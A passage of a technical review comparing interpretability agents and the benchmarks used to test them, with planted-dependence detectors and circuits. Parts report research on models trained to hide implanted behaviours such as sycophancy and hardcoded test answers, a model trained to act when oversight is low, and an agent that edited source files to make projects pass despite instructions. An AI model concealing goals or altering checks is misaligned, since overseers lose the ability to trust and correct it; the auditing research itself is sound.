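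| Refine | The activation partly matches the prediction | Changes the hypothesis and writes a new test |
| Refute | The activation directly contradicts the prediction | Keeps the hypothesis and writes a different test |

The word "refute" is misleading here because SAGE keeps the hypothesis. Keeping it makes some sense, since a single failure may come from a badly written test. But this also gives a wrong hypothesis several chances to pass, and SAGE may accept it if a later text happens to activate the feature for another reason.

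HYVE is much stricter. Khan and colleagues instruct it to count an ambiguous result as a refutation, state which claim the result contradicted, and address in its next hypothesis why the last one failed. But HYVE can discard a correct hypothesis because of a bug. If its code still fails after five attempts, it has to decide on whatever evidence it has, which will often be ambiguous and so count as a refutation. Of the four language models used to run HYVE, GPT-5.4 designed the soundest tests, but only 52% of its code executions succeeded, and it left more components unresolved than Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3.1 Pro did.

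Stating which claim failed lets the agent keep the rest of the hypothesis. Khan and colleagues give an example from a circuit that adds three numbers in Llama-3-8B, an open language model. One attention head attends mostly to the third number. HYVE first hypothesized that this head is the main route by which the third number reaches the end of the text, where the model produces its answer. If so, switching the head off should have reduced the model's accuracy, but it didn't.

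HYVE still held that the head carries the third number, but dropped the claim that it is the main route. Its second hypothesis was that the head is a backup that matters only when two other heads are off. Switching off all three did reduce accuracy further. In Khan and colleagues' own tests, switching off this head when the other two were already off also lowered accuracy, from 41.4% to 12.1%. HYVE's revision is another case of narrowing because it added a condition.

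InterpAgent keeps its old hypotheses and ranks them against the new ones, so a bad revision doesn't erase a good earlier explanation. Each revision is supposed to differ from earlier attempts in both meaning and structure, but the French refinements are so alike that the agent evidently doesn't always manage this.

At the end of a run, InterpAgent reports more than one meaning if at least two hypotheses with different meanings have enough support and neither is at least as good as the other on every measure. For the feature just discussed, "coding snippets and equations" had an average rank of 2.29 and "terms related to medical research and methodologies" had 2.57. The activations support the first much more strongly, with a Cohen's d of 13.07 compared with 0.99. The p-value for the medical label was 0.064, above the usual cutoff of 0.05. That label ranked so high mainly because a language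 model rated it a good fit for the examples. The report of two meanings is therefore best read as a reason for more tests, ideally with code, medical texts and other technical writing.

### Repairing one part at a time

DAFI writes one hypothesis about a feature's inputs, one about its outputs, and a third, the functional hypothesis, about how the two are connected. For example, one feature responds to tourism and promotes names such as "Malibu" and "Kauai", so its functional hypothesis is that it links tourism to particular destinations. A language model rates the functional hypothesis from 1 to 5, and it passes with a rating of at least 4.

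Each hypothesis has its own score, so DAFI can repair the one that failed and leave the others alone. If the output description scores badly, DAFI can look at more of the tokens whose scores changed, amplify the feature in different texts, or rewrite the description, all without collecting the input evidence again. This saves computation and prevents a good input description from getting worse by chance when a language model rewrites it.

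If a repair improves one score and lowers another, DAFI goes back to the best earlier version and tries a different kind of repair, or stops. It always returns the three hypotheses from the same round, because the functional hypothesis refers to the other two.

Liu and colleagues ran this procedure on 250 features of Gemma-2-2B. All three hypotheses passed for 20 features (8%) at the start and 200 (80%) at the end. Features took 2.92 rounds on average. Fifty features never passed, but only 8 features reached the limit of 10 rounds, so DAFI stopped early on at least 42, presumably because its repairs were no longer helping.

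DAFI also learns from earlier features. It stores successful repairs as "case skills" and turns recurring patterns into general skills. These skills are written advice about which hypotheses to try, which contexts to probe and how strongly to intervene. Liu and colleagues had DAFI collect skills from 120 features and, after every 20, tested it on the same 50 held-out features. The share of held-out features for which all three hypotheses passed rose from 58% to 92%, and the average number of rounds fell from 4.00 to 2.42. Most of the gain in the pass rate came from the first 20 features DAFI learned from.

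The skills also helped on a different model, Qwen3-1.7B, though less. The average input score rose from 75.3% to 80.5% and the output score from 41.7% to 49.0%, while the agent used 14.5% fewer tokens.

A gain of 17 features out of 50 is too large to be chance. But the skills come from repairs that raised DAFI's scores, and whether a held-out feature passes depends on the same kind of scores. DAFI may have learned to explain features better, to write explanations that pass its tests, or both. The second is possible because the Italian hypothesis passed the input test perfectly while missing the strongest activation. Scoring the explanations on activating text from a large collection, instead of text DAFI wrote, would help distinguish better explanations from ones that only pass the tests.

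### When each agent stops

| Agent | Condition for stopping | Limit | Result if the condition isn't met |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAIA | Mean scores of the two test groups differ enough | 10 rounds | The conclusion that best matched the scores |
| SAGE | Every hypothesis is accepted or rejected | A maximum number of turns, then up to 3 reviews | A conclusion from the evidence so far |
| InterpAgent | The top hypothesis is stable and new controls reveal no more mistakes | 4 or 5 rounds | The top-ranked hypothesis |
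| HYVE | A test supports the hypothesis | 3 hypotheses per component | The latest hypothesis, as a tentative explanation |
| DAFI | All three hypotheses pass | 10 rounds | The best set of three |

InterpAgent's stopping condition has three parts. The same hypothesis must rank first in consecutive rounds, its average rank must improve by less than 0.5, and new negative controls must not reveal further counterexamples. The first two parts measure only whether the explanation has stopped changing. An agent that can't generate better hypotheses would also meet them, so the condition relies mostly on the third part to catch a wrong explanation.

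**Stopping after the first of two dependences.** Consider again the detector that prefers benches that are either wooden or on a beach. Suppose these benches score 0.9 and all others score 0.2, and that SAIA concludes "wooden benches". All ten predicted-high images score 0.9. If one of the ten predicted-low images happens to show a metal bench on a beach, the mean of that group is

$$\frac{9 \times 0.2 + 0.9}{10} = 0.27$$

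The difference between the groups is 0.63, compared with 0.70 for a correct explanation. This would probably pass a threshold loose enough to allow for some noise. SAIA would then stop without studying the beach picture, because it reflects on the images only after a conclusion fails. Li and colleagues suggest that SAIA found both attributes in only one of five detectors of this kind probably because it stopped early.

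To avoid this, the agent could look at individual exceptions even when the averages are good. It could also search again without the known attribute. For the bench detector, this means generating only non-wooden benches, in many settings, and checking whether any score high. Li and colleagues propose a tree-structured search for several dependences, which would make a step like this routine.

An explanation that an agent returns because it ran out of budget is weaker than one that passed its tests, but readers can't tell which kind they have unless the agent reports it. HYVE keeps its latest hypothesis as tentative, yet the instructions for its final summary state that all the components "have been validated", so the summary may present a guess as a tested result. The latest hypothesis also isn't necessarily the best of the three, and HYVE has no score for choosing among them. Khan and colleagues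 themselves recommend keeping failed and incomplete experiments visible to human reviewers.

Raising the limit on rounds is often affordable. InterpAgent costs about $0.006 per feature with GPT-4o mini, and Marin-Llobet and Ferrando estimate $0.12 with GPT-5.4. HYVE costs more, at $1.76 per circuit with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and $0.40 with Gemini 3.1 Pro, because it writes and debugs code. But more rounds help only if the agent has new hypotheses to test, and they give a wrong explanation more chances to pass.

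**Stopping at a lucky result.** An agent that tests explanations over many rounds risks accepting a wrong one by chance, as happens when testing many hypotheses. If a wrong explanation has a 10% chance of passing in any one round, an agent that stops at the first pass has a 65% chance of accepting a wrong one within ten rounds ($1 - 0.9^{10}$). This is a worst case because it assumes that every round produces a wrong explanation of the same quality. Requiring each explanation to pass a second test on fresh images would lower the figure to about 10%, but the agent would also sometimes reject a correct explanation. If a correct one has a 90% chance of passing a single test, it would have an 81% chance of passing both.

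Choosing the highest score from several rounds causes a similar problem, and InterpAgent's results on the French feature show how noisy the scores can be. The third and fourth refinements both describe informal French in discussions of technology, and they differ mainly in whether they mention troubleshooting or "pragmatic usage". But the fourth had a Cohen's d of 1.39, while the third had −0.72, meaning its controls activated the feature more than its predicted positives did. Most of that gap probably comes from the particular prompts the language model wrote for each version.

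This noise also affects Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's main evidence that refinement works. They ranked each feature's original one-shot explanation against the explanations from up to four rounds of refinement. If all five explanations were equally good and the ranking were random, a refined one would come first 80% of the time, because four of the five are refined. A refined explanation came first for 79% of 300 features with Gemini 2.5 Pro and for 83% of 60 features with Claude 4 Sonnet. With GPT-4o mini the figure was 64%, so the original came first more often than chance would predict.

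The comparison with chance assumes that most runs lasted all four rounds. They probably did, since the fourth refinement won about as often as the others with Gemini and Claude. These win rates can't show whether refinement helps on average, though the French label did improve. A fairer comparison would be to choose one refined explanation per feature, then score it and the original on the same new prompts. Each would then win half the time by chance.

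## Testing agents on models with a planted dependence

Nobody knows in advance what an ordinary model depends on, so several groups have built models with planted dependences. They can then compare an agent's explanation with the planted dependence and check whether revising the explanation brings it closer.

### FIND's functions

Schwettmann and colleagues made the first large collection of this kind, FIND, in 2023. It contains more than 2,000 functions with known definitions. About 1,000 take numbers, about 1,000 take strings of letters, and the rest take words and imitate parts of a language model.

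To imitate a neuron, Schwettmann and colleagues gave a language model called Vicuna a concept, such as "road transport", and told it to answer 1 if a word is associated with the concept and 0 if it isn't. The function's value is the probability of a 1:

$$s = \frac{p_1}{p_0 + p_1}$$

Words that people had listed for a concept scored 0.85 on average, and words from other concepts scored 0.08, so the known answer is reliable but not perfect.

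In one run on the road transport function, an agent using GPT-4 tried some everyday words and found that "car" scored high. It then tried other vehicles and concluded that the function responds to ground transportation vehicles. This explanation is slightly too broad, because "bus" had scored 0.98 and "train" only 0.13. The agent had both results before it wrote the explanation.

The same agent made a bigger mistake on a numerical function that stays at 9.7, drops steeply around $x = 5.7$ and then stays at 0.7. It found both levels but placed the drop between −6 and 0, although its own measurements were 8.05 at $x = 5$ and 1.23 at $x = 7$. Schwettmann and colleagues found that agents made this kind of mistake across the benchmark, describing a function's overall behaviour but missing local details. Some functions, for example, return a country's capital except for countries in one region,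 and an agent that doesn't try that region won't find the exception. The best agent failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately.

FIND also lets researchers compare experimenting with just looking at examples. For the word functions, Schwettmann and colleagues ran GPT-4 in three ways. The examples were two inputs related to the function and eight unrelated ones.

| What GPT-4 could use | Score on concepts | Score on relations (such as country to capital) |
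|---|---|---|
| Its own experiments | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| Given examples | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| Given examples, then its own experiments | 0.89 | 0.92 |

When the agent could only run experiments, it did badly on concepts because it tended to start with words like "apple" and "dog", from which it could learn nothing about a function that responds to arachnids. When it had examples to start from, running experiments as well raised its score on relations by 0.18 but left its score on concepts unchanged.

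The scoring may explain part of that difference. A judge model reads the explanation and chooses which of three inputs fits it, so guessing would score 0.33. The two wrong inputs come from other functions chosen at random. If the inputs are "bus", "skiing" and "Athena", the judge would choose "bus" whether the explanation was "road transport" or "ground transport", so experiments could have made the concept explanations more exact without raising the score.

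The language models in this test are now far out of date, and the scores are mainly of historical interest, but the approach has lasted. MIT CSAIL's *MIT researchers advance automated interpretability in AI models* describes how MAIA's developers checked it on artificial neurons with known behaviour, and used predictions on unseen data only for real neurons.

### How SAIA's test detectors work

Li and colleagues built 130 image detectors to test SAIA. Like the vase detector, each one combines an object detector, Grounding DINO, with a second model that checks for the attribute. The second model is FairFace if the attribute is a person's age or gender. For all other attributes, it is SigLIP, which matches pictures with text such as "a red bus".

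Let $O(x)$ be Grounding DINO's score for picture $x$, and let $\alpha$ be the strength of the planted reliance. In a poster about the work, Li and colleagues give the final score as

$$C(x) = \begin{cases} O(x) & \text{if the object and the attribute are present} \\ (1-\alpha)\,O(x) & \text{if only the object is present} \\ \text{a random value from 0 to 0.1} & \text{if the object is absent} \end{cases}$$

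Suppose Grounding DINO gives a photograph of an empty vase a score of 0.80. SigLIP finds no flowers, so the detector that relies on flowers in vases reduces the score to 0.40 with $\alpha = 0.5$, or to 0.08 with $\alpha = 0.9$. If flowers are added and Grounding DINO's score stays the same, the detector returns the full 0.80. With $\alpha = 0.9$, an empty vase scores about the same as a picture with no vase, so the detector has in effect stopped detecting empty vases.

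The paper describes $\alpha$ inconsistently. It defines $\alpha$ as the number that multiplies the score when the attribute is missing, but also states that a higher $\alpha$ means stronger reliance. If $\alpha$ were the multiplier, the empty vase would score 0.72 at $\alpha = 0.9$ and 0.40 at $\alpha = 0.5$, so the higher value would mean weaker reliance. The appendix likewise lists $\alpha = 1$ as no discount, but reports that accuracy collapses as $\alpha$ rises above 0.5. The poster's formula is almost certainly the right one, because the agents' explanations scored higher at $\alpha = 0.9$, which fits a stronger dependence.

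Li and colleagues count 18 kinds of reliance, including five colours, two materials and six settings. Grouped more broadly, the detectors are:

| Reliance | Detectors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 25 | A bus detector that prefers red buses |
| Material | 6 | A bowl detector that prefers ceramic bowls |
| Setting | 33 | A bird detector that prefers birds on beaches |
| State of the object | 7 | A vase detector that prefers vases with flowers |
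| Age or gender, following a stereotype | 30 | An apron detector that prefers women wearing the apron |
| Age or gender, against the stereotype | 30 | An apron detector that prefers men wearing the apron |

(These counts come from the published lists, which contain 131 entries instead of 130.)

Li and colleagues call the last group counterfactual. It uses the same objects as the group above it but reverses the preferences, which makes it a good check for guessing. An agent that ignored the scores and always named the stereotype would get all 30 stereotyped detectors right and all 30 counterfactual ones wrong.

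### Scores over the rounds

The poster shows SAIA working on a suit detector. The agent first tested black suits and corporate settings, and concluded that the detector relies on corporate settings. On new pictures, however, some suits in corporate settings scored low and some suits elsewhere scored high. The agent then tested the viewing angle and the wearer's gender, and concluded that the detector relies on the wearer being a man. The example pictures that fit this conclusion scored between 0.65 and 0.75, and those that didn't scored between 0.17 and 0.27. One of the planted dependences is a suit detector's preference for men, so the revised conclusion appears to be correct.

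To see whether this happens in general, Li and colleagues compared SAIA with three alternatives that don't reflect on a failed conclusion:

- A method in the style of MILAN writes a one-shot explanation from the exemplars.
- An agent in the style of MAIA runs experiments with the same tools and language model as SAIA, and stops at its first conclusion.
- An ensemble runs ten of these MAIA-style agents separately and keeps the explanation with the highest predictiveness score.

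Li and colleagues plot SAIA's average predictiveness score over the rounds. The score rises fairly steadily and ends above all three alternatives at both $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.9$. It approaches the score of the correct description, which they include as an upper bound. The curve levels off early at $\alpha = 0.9$, while at $\alpha = 0.5$ the scores are lower, fluctuate more in the first rounds and take longer to level off.

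A rising curve doesn't by itself show that SAIA learns from its failures. Suppose that half of an agent's conclusions score 0.9 and the other half score 0.6, regardless of what happened in earlier rounds. If the agent keeps a conclusion that scores 0.9 and tries again after one that scores 0.6, its average rises from 0.75 in the first round to 0.83 in the second and 0.86 in the third, only because it has had more attempts.

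That makes the ensemble the most informative comparison. It also gets ten attempts, and in this example at least one of them would almost certainly be good. SAIA still scored higher, so it probably gained something from studying its failed predictions.

The problem is that Li and colleagues grade SAIA on nearly the same measure it revises against. During a run, SAIA keeps revising until its conclusion separates 10 pictures that should score high from 10 that should score low. The predictiveness score then tests the final explanation on 10 pictures of each kind, made in the same way. The MILAN-style method and the single MAIA-style agent get no feedback from this kind of test, and the ensemble uses such a test only to choose among finished explanations.

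SAIA could therefore improve its score with wrong explanations that happen to suit the image generator, such as "ties in offices" for the tie detector. A second measure avoids this problem by comparing the explanation with the planted answer.

### Closeness to the right answer

For the second measure, Li and colleagues gave GPT-4 the correct description of a detector and two explanations, one from SAIA and one from an alternative, and asked which explanation was closer in meaning to the description. They ran each comparison ten times. At $\alpha = 0.9$, GPT-4 chose SAIA's explanation 59%, 60% and 62% of the time against the three alternatives. It chose SAIA's less often at the weaker setting.

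Guessing would give 50%, so this is a small advantage. The judge would prefer SAIA's explanation 60% of the time if it were clearly better for a fifth of the detectors and the judge chose at random for the rest. Many of the detectors are easy, so the judge probably often has to choose between equally good explanations, such as when both methods answer "prefers red buses".

The margin is also less certain than the ten repetitions might suggest, since asking about the same pair again adds little information. If the judge always gave the same answer for a pair, the standard error over 130 detectors would be

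$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{130}} \approx 0.04$$

and 60% would be a little over two standard errors above guessing. The advantage is probably real, but it is much less impressive than the curves. Li and colleagues don't report how many of the 130 explanations were correct. That would have been the most useful number, because forced choices can't distinguish an agent that is nearly always right from one that is usually wrong but slightly closer than its rival.

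SAIA's explanations had lower predictiveness scores for the counterfactual detectors than for the stereotyped ones, as expected if its language model and image generator share the stereotypes. But the counterfactual scores also rose over the rounds at both values of $\alpha$, which reciting stereotypes alone would not explain.

### Two planted attributes

Li and colleagues made ten more detectors that each rely on two attributes. They used five pairs, such as red buses and city streets, or aprons on women and kitchens. For each pair, one detector gives a full score only when both attributes are present (AND), and the other does so when at least one is present (OR).

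| Detectors | Agent | Found neither | Found one | Found both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | SAIA | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| AND | MAIA | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| OR | SAIA | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| OR | MAIA | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

The AND result is the clearest evidence in the paper that self-reflection leads to the right answer, because it is based on correct attributes instead of predictions. With five detectors, a single success changes the rate by 20 percentage points. Even so, if the two agents were equally good and had four full successes between them, SAIA would get all four only about 2% of the time.

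SAIA's tests work well for AND detectors, which respond only when two conditions are both met. If the agent concludes that a detector responds to wooden benches when it also needs a beach, some of the new pictures of wooden benches will probably be set away from a beach and score low. The conclusion then fails the test, and the low-scoring pictures show the agent what is missing.

Stopping too early can explain SAIA's failure on the one OR detector for which it found a single attribute, but not on the three for which it found neither. Li and colleagues' example suggests another problem, which is that the agent can name something that occurs alongside the cause. For the detector that prefers benches that are wooden or on a beach, SAIA reported "traditional park benches with backrests in natural settings". Such benches are often wooden, so they often score high, and SAIA's test didn't reveal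 the mistake. Changing only the material, while keeping the backrest and the park the same, would have revealed it.

### Circuits compiled from programs

Khan and colleagues faced a harder problem with HYVE because they needed to know the role of every component in a circuit. They started from programs in RASP, a small programming language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer. The Tracr compiler turns these programs into working transformers with very unnatural weights. An earlier project, InterpBench, retrained these transformers so that their weights look more like those of ordinary models while each component keeps its role.

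In the program for the running fraction of "x", for example, one line checks each letter and another computes the average. InterpBench records which component carries out each line. Khan and colleagues traced 163 components in 84 circuits back to the programs in this way, and they call the collection AgenticInterpBench. They left out the circuit that completes sentences with "Mary", because a language model may have memorized the published answer.

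HYVE labels each component with one of five roles, describes in words what the component does, and states what task the whole circuit performs. Two language models grade the descriptions and the stated task, and Khan and colleagues keep the lower grade. They also ran HYVE without its testing stage, so its first hypothesis about each component became the final one.

| Language model | Correct role labels | Description quality | Correct tasks | Correct tasks without testing | Code runs without errors |
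|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.93 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Qwen-3-Coder | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.62 |

The role labels are less impressive than they look, because most of them can be guessed from the component type. Of the 120 MLPs, 72 are "mappers", which transform the information at one position, and 32 of the 43 attention heads are "aggregators". Calling every MLP a mapper and every attention head an aggregator, without running any experiment, would be right for 104 of the 163 components, or 0.64, and Qwen-3-Coder scores only slightly higher.

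The task scores also overstate how much the agents learned about the circuits. HYVE sees examples of the circuit's inputs and outputs, and its instructions tell it to trust these examples if they conflict with what it found inside the model. It can therefore sometimes work out the task without understanding any component.

Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, without HYVE's fixed procedure. Claude Code described the tasks correctly as often as HYVE did with the same language model. But it intervened on the circuit in only 15 of the 31 cases, and in four it didn't load the model.

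The descriptions are the best measure of whether an agent understood the components, and the highest description score is 0.59. A description that has the main role right but some details wrong gets half marks. For the attention head that averages the "x" marks, HYVE correctly wrote that the head computes a running fraction, but wrongly added that it attends mainly to positions with an "x". The head attends equally to all earlier positions. One of HYVE's plans was to switch the head off and see whether the fraction changed. The output would change under either description, so this test can't reveal the mistake.

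Weak tests like this were common. Human raters scored how well HYVE's planned experiments tested its hypotheses, on a scale from 0 to 2. The average scores were 1.71 for GPT-5.4 (the highest), 1.41 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 1.24 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.71 for Qwen-3-Coder (the lowest). The raters agreed only moderately, so small differences mean little. In their code, the agents often got array dimensions wrong, misused the provided intervention functions, or miscounted positions because of the marker at the start of each text. Khan and colleagues conclude that most failures of the stronger models came from the plans and the code rather than the first hypotheses.

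Testing improved the final answers, but by very different amounts. When HYVE tested its hypotheses, it described about 12 more of the 84 tasks correctly with Gemini 3.1 Pro and about 8 more with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The gains with GPT-5.4 and Qwen-3-Coder were small enough to be due to chance. GPT-5.4's frequent code failures may be why testing helped it so little. The comparison removes both the tests and the opportunity to revise at once, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

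### Language models with implanted behaviours

The benchmarks above have the agent study one score or a few components. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted a behaviour in a whole language model and had an agent look for it. The 14 behaviours include flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions and hardcoding the answers to programming tests. Sheshadri and colleagues trained each behaviour into Llama 3.3 70B in four ways, which gave 56 models, and trained the models not to admit to the behaviour when asked.

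The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, chatted with the subject model and in most set-ups had one extra tool. It could make up to ten guesses at the end, and a run succeeded if any was right. This scoring is much more lenient than for SAIA and HYVE, which each give a single answer. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone and in 58.0% with the best tool, which had another language model write many varied openings for the subject model to continue.

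Tools that reveal the model's internal activity helped much less, although their evidence was decisive in some cases. For example, one model is sceptical of proposals to regulate AI. The agent found this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with SAE features, which pointed to AI governance and criticism of government.

More often the agent had the evidence but didn't reach the right hypothesis. For the model that hardcodes test answers, the SAE tool returned features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent went on to ask general questions about puzzles and code. For a model that gets more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on, the agent read summaries that described exactly this behavior but concluded that the model was sycophantic.

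Evidence can also lead an agent away from a good line of investigation. In some runs, agents had summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated auditing tool. Agents that read the summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of them used those questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. Their overall success rate was 30.9%, lower than that of agents with chat alone.

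Sheshadri and colleagues don't compare runs with and without revision, so AuditBench doesn't show how much revising helps. It does show that revision depends on the agent thinking of the right hypothesis at some point, since agents could check a hypothesis fairly easily but struggled to come up with the right one. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) reports a related result from 20 tasks with expert answers instead of planted ones. Success depended on careful tests and informative counterexamples, not on how much an agent explored. Claude Haiku 4.5 was a small model even when it was new, and stronger agents may well do better.

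### How far planted dependences resemble learned ones

AuditBench provides the most direct evidence that an agent's score on planted models depends partly on the method used to plant the behaviour. Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models from the easiest training method and 22.2% on models from the hardest, although the 14 behaviours were the same. The easiest models had learned from documents describing the behaviour, while the hardest had learned from example conversations and had stronger training against confessing. Nobody knows which method comes closest to ordinary training.

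One reason for the difference may be that training on a narrow subject leaves traces all over a model. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares the internal activity of 33 such models with that of the originals they came from, using the first few tokens of ordinary web text unrelated to the training subject. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the difference in activity still corresponded to words like "culinary".

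Compared with agents that could only chat with the model, an agent that could see these differences did more than twice as well at naming the general subject of the training and over 30 times as well at naming the details. A model that learned a dependence gradually from varied data might not have such an obvious trace. Adding unrelated text to the training data mostly removed the traces, though sometimes the model then learned the intended behaviour less well.

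SAIA's detectors don't have this problem, because the agent sees only their scores, but they are artificial in other ways. The planted attribute is either present or absent, and its absence always reduces the score by the same proportion. A learned dependence is more likely to come in degrees and to vary with the rest of the picture. It also may not have a simple name, whereas every planted attribute started out as a short phrase.

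The planted reductions of 50% and 90% are at least plausible in size. For comparison, YOLOv8's average pedestrian score was 39% lower on generated pictures without the property that SAIA named, and 86% lower on photographs without it.

The planted answer may also be incomplete. Grounding DINO is itself a trained network and probably has other biases, such as toward large objects in the middle of a picture. If SAIA correctly reported one of these, the benchmark would count the report as wrong. Sheshadri and colleagues mention the same difficulty with Llama, which already behaved oddly in some ways before they trained it.

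AgenticInterpBench's circuits are small, with two components on average, and perform well-defined tasks such as counting and sorting. InterpBench's retraining also discourages parts outside the circuit from contributing. In ordinary models, other parts often contribute, as with the backup head in Llama-3's addition circuit. HYVE receives the list of relevant components, which someone studying a new behaviour would first have to find.

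Some researchers accept this lack of realism on purpose. For *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 language models to make yes-or-no decisions by following random decision trees, so they know exactly which facts each decision depends on. For example, a model might approve an action only if oversight is low and logging is off. An agent gets ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with the output of one interpretability tool, and has to predict the rest. It can't choose its own tests, so the benchmark doesn't measure revision. When the models gave no explanation of their decisions or a false one, the best tools improved accuracy by only 3 to 5 percentage points, and SAE features didn't reliably help. Zhong and colleagues argue that such failures are informative even though the models are artificial, because a method that does poorly in a simple, favourable setting is unlikely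 to succeed in a harder one.

The argument works if planted dependences are easier to find in every way, which isn't certain. A random decision tree follows no pattern in the world, so an agent can't guess it from common sense. Ordinary models learn from data about the world, and their dependences often make sense in hindsight, as when a model relies on crosswalks to recognize pedestrians. SAIA's lower scores on the counterfactual detectors suggest that this kind of plausibility helps an agent. An agent could therefore do worse on some planted models than on real ones. Success on planted models may not carry over to real ones either, since it may depend on the clean switch in SAIA's detectors or the traces that narrow training leaves in language models.

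All of SAIA's detectors and all of AuditBench's models have something planted in them, so an agent that always reports a dependence is never wrong to do so, and the tests don't measure how often it would report one that isn't there. Li and colleagues could easily measure this by setting $\alpha$ to 0, which leaves Grounding DINO's score unchanged whether or not the attribute is present. It would be a clear false alarm if SAIA still reported that the vase detector relies on flowers when photographs of the same vases with and without flowers scored the same.

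## Comparing agents with published human analyses

Models with planted dependences have known answers, but they may not resemble ordinary models. Another way to check an agent is to see whether it explains part of an ordinary model the same way people already have. Haklay and colleagues did this in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*. Their agent appeared competitive with human experts, but they found several reasons not to trust the comparison.

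### Six published circuits

Haklay and colleagues took six circuits from earlier research and used the published roles of the components as an answer key:

| Task | Subject model | Components in the key | Roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing "John gave a drink to" with "Mary" | GPT-2 small | 18 | 6 |
| The same task | Pythia-160M | 14 | 7 |
| Choosing an end year for a war that is later than its start year | GPT-2 small | 12 | 2 |
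| Completing an acronym such as "CEO" | GPT-2 small | 8 | 3 |
| Recalling the colour of an object | GPT-2 XL | 27 | 3 |
| Recalling which object is in a box | LLaMA-7B | 61 | 4 |

The agent, which runs on Claude Opus 4.1, studies one given component at a time, so it doesn't have to find the circuit. It starts with some of the task's prompts and a few initial measurements. It has three main tools. Attention maps show which words an attention head reads from. The logit lens treats a component's output as if it were the model's final prediction and lists the words it promotes. The third is activation patching, which the agent's instructions require because the other two don't intervene on the model.

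In each round, the agent analyses its latest results, writes 2 to 5 hypotheses and designs experiments to choose between them. It averages 4.5 rounds and 14.2 tool calls per component. A language model then sorts the components into groups with similar roles, and GPT-5 judges whether the agent's explanations match the published ones.

For comparison, Haklay and colleagues had Claude write a one-shot explanation of each component from a fixed set of results. These explanations matched the published ones about as well as the agent's did. For an SAE feature, an agent's explanation and a one-shot label can be compared by how well they predict activations on new text. Here the main measure is agreement with the published explanations, so the result could mean that the agent's experiments added little, or that the measure can't detect what they added.

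### What a matching answer leaves out

Haklay and colleagues publish part of the agent's run on head 9 in layer 9 of GPT-2 small (written 9.9), one of the name-mover heads. The first measurements show that, at the end of the sentence, the head puts over 80% of its attention on the recipient's name, and the logit lens often gives that name a probability above 0.9. An explanation written from these numbers alone could easily match the published role.

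The agent nevertheless proposed five explanations. For example, the head might respond only to acts of giving, to whichever person is not acting, or to the name that comes first. The agent tried other verbs ("talked to", "listened to"), reversed the order of the names, added a third person and replaced the people with companies. These tests are useful, and several are near-miss controls, but the agent gets no credit for them if the one-shot explanation gives a similar description without them.

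The agent's conclusion also contains mistakes that a judge could miss when comparing it with the published analysis. It describes the head as finding the person who isn't acting and promoting that person's name. According to Wang and colleagues, the S-inhibition heads select the name, and a name-mover head copies whichever name it attends to. The agent also concluded that the head carries information about structure and not about particular names, which is hard to reconcile with copying a name. But in both accounts the head promotes the recipient's name, so a judge could reasonably accept the agent's summary.

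*The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that checks the code and data behind interpretability research as well as the report, and tests it on 30 projects, 20 by research agents and 10 by people. In one project, a research agent had to replicate the GPT-2 circuit that chooses "Mary". It reported that its replication "strongly supports" the published account, so a judge who compared only conclusions would have marked it correct. But its circuit on its own retained −4.2% of the full model's preference for the right name, which means that on average it slightly favored the wrong one. Bai and colleagues suspect that the research agent remembered the published conclusion.

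Another research agent claimed to have found the components that detect unanswerable questions. Switching them off had only 73% of the effect of switching off random components.

The checking agent agreed with human experts on more than 80% of its judgments. When it didn't have the code or couldn't run it, agreement fell to about 45%, partly because it then failed too many projects. Only one expert judged each project, and all the experts were among the paper's authors. The agent also needs supervision, because in early runs it sometimes edited the source files to make a project pass, although it had been told not to.

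### Mistakes in the answer key

The published answer can be wrong about a component. Haklay and colleagues checked a head that earlier researchers had labelled a previous-token head, meaning that it attends to the token just before the current one. In 150 examples, the previous token received the most attention only 42% of the time. If the agent had described what the head does in the other 58%, the judge might have marked that description wrong.

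Haklay and colleagues found a similar problem in the LLaMA-7B circuit. The prompts for this task list the contents of several boxes and end with something like "Box F contains the". The key labels 40 heads as value fetchers, which attend to the correct object and copy its name to the end of the prompt. When they tested these heads on 500 examples, only 12 of the 40 attended most strongly to the correct object at least half the time, and one head did so in 2% of examples. For five heads, the logit lens ranked a wrong object from the list first more than half the time. The label may still be true of the group, since the heads that do fetch the object could outweigh the others, but it is a poor standard for judging an explanation of a single head.

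A component can also have more than one role. In the same key, head 11.23 belongs to three of the four groups and head 12.23 to two.

The Pythia-160M answer key comes from *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024), which tests whether a circuit's algorithm stays the same during training. The paper uses cutoffs to classify heads. For example, a head that directly affects the output counts as a name mover if its copy score, which measures how reliably it promotes the names it attends to, is above 10%. The three name movers that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small score above 95%. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that such cutoffs "can be arbitrary" but argue that the comparison is still fair because the same cutoffs apply throughout training. That is reasonable for their purpose, but an agent loses marks if it disagrees with the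 key about a head near a cutoff.

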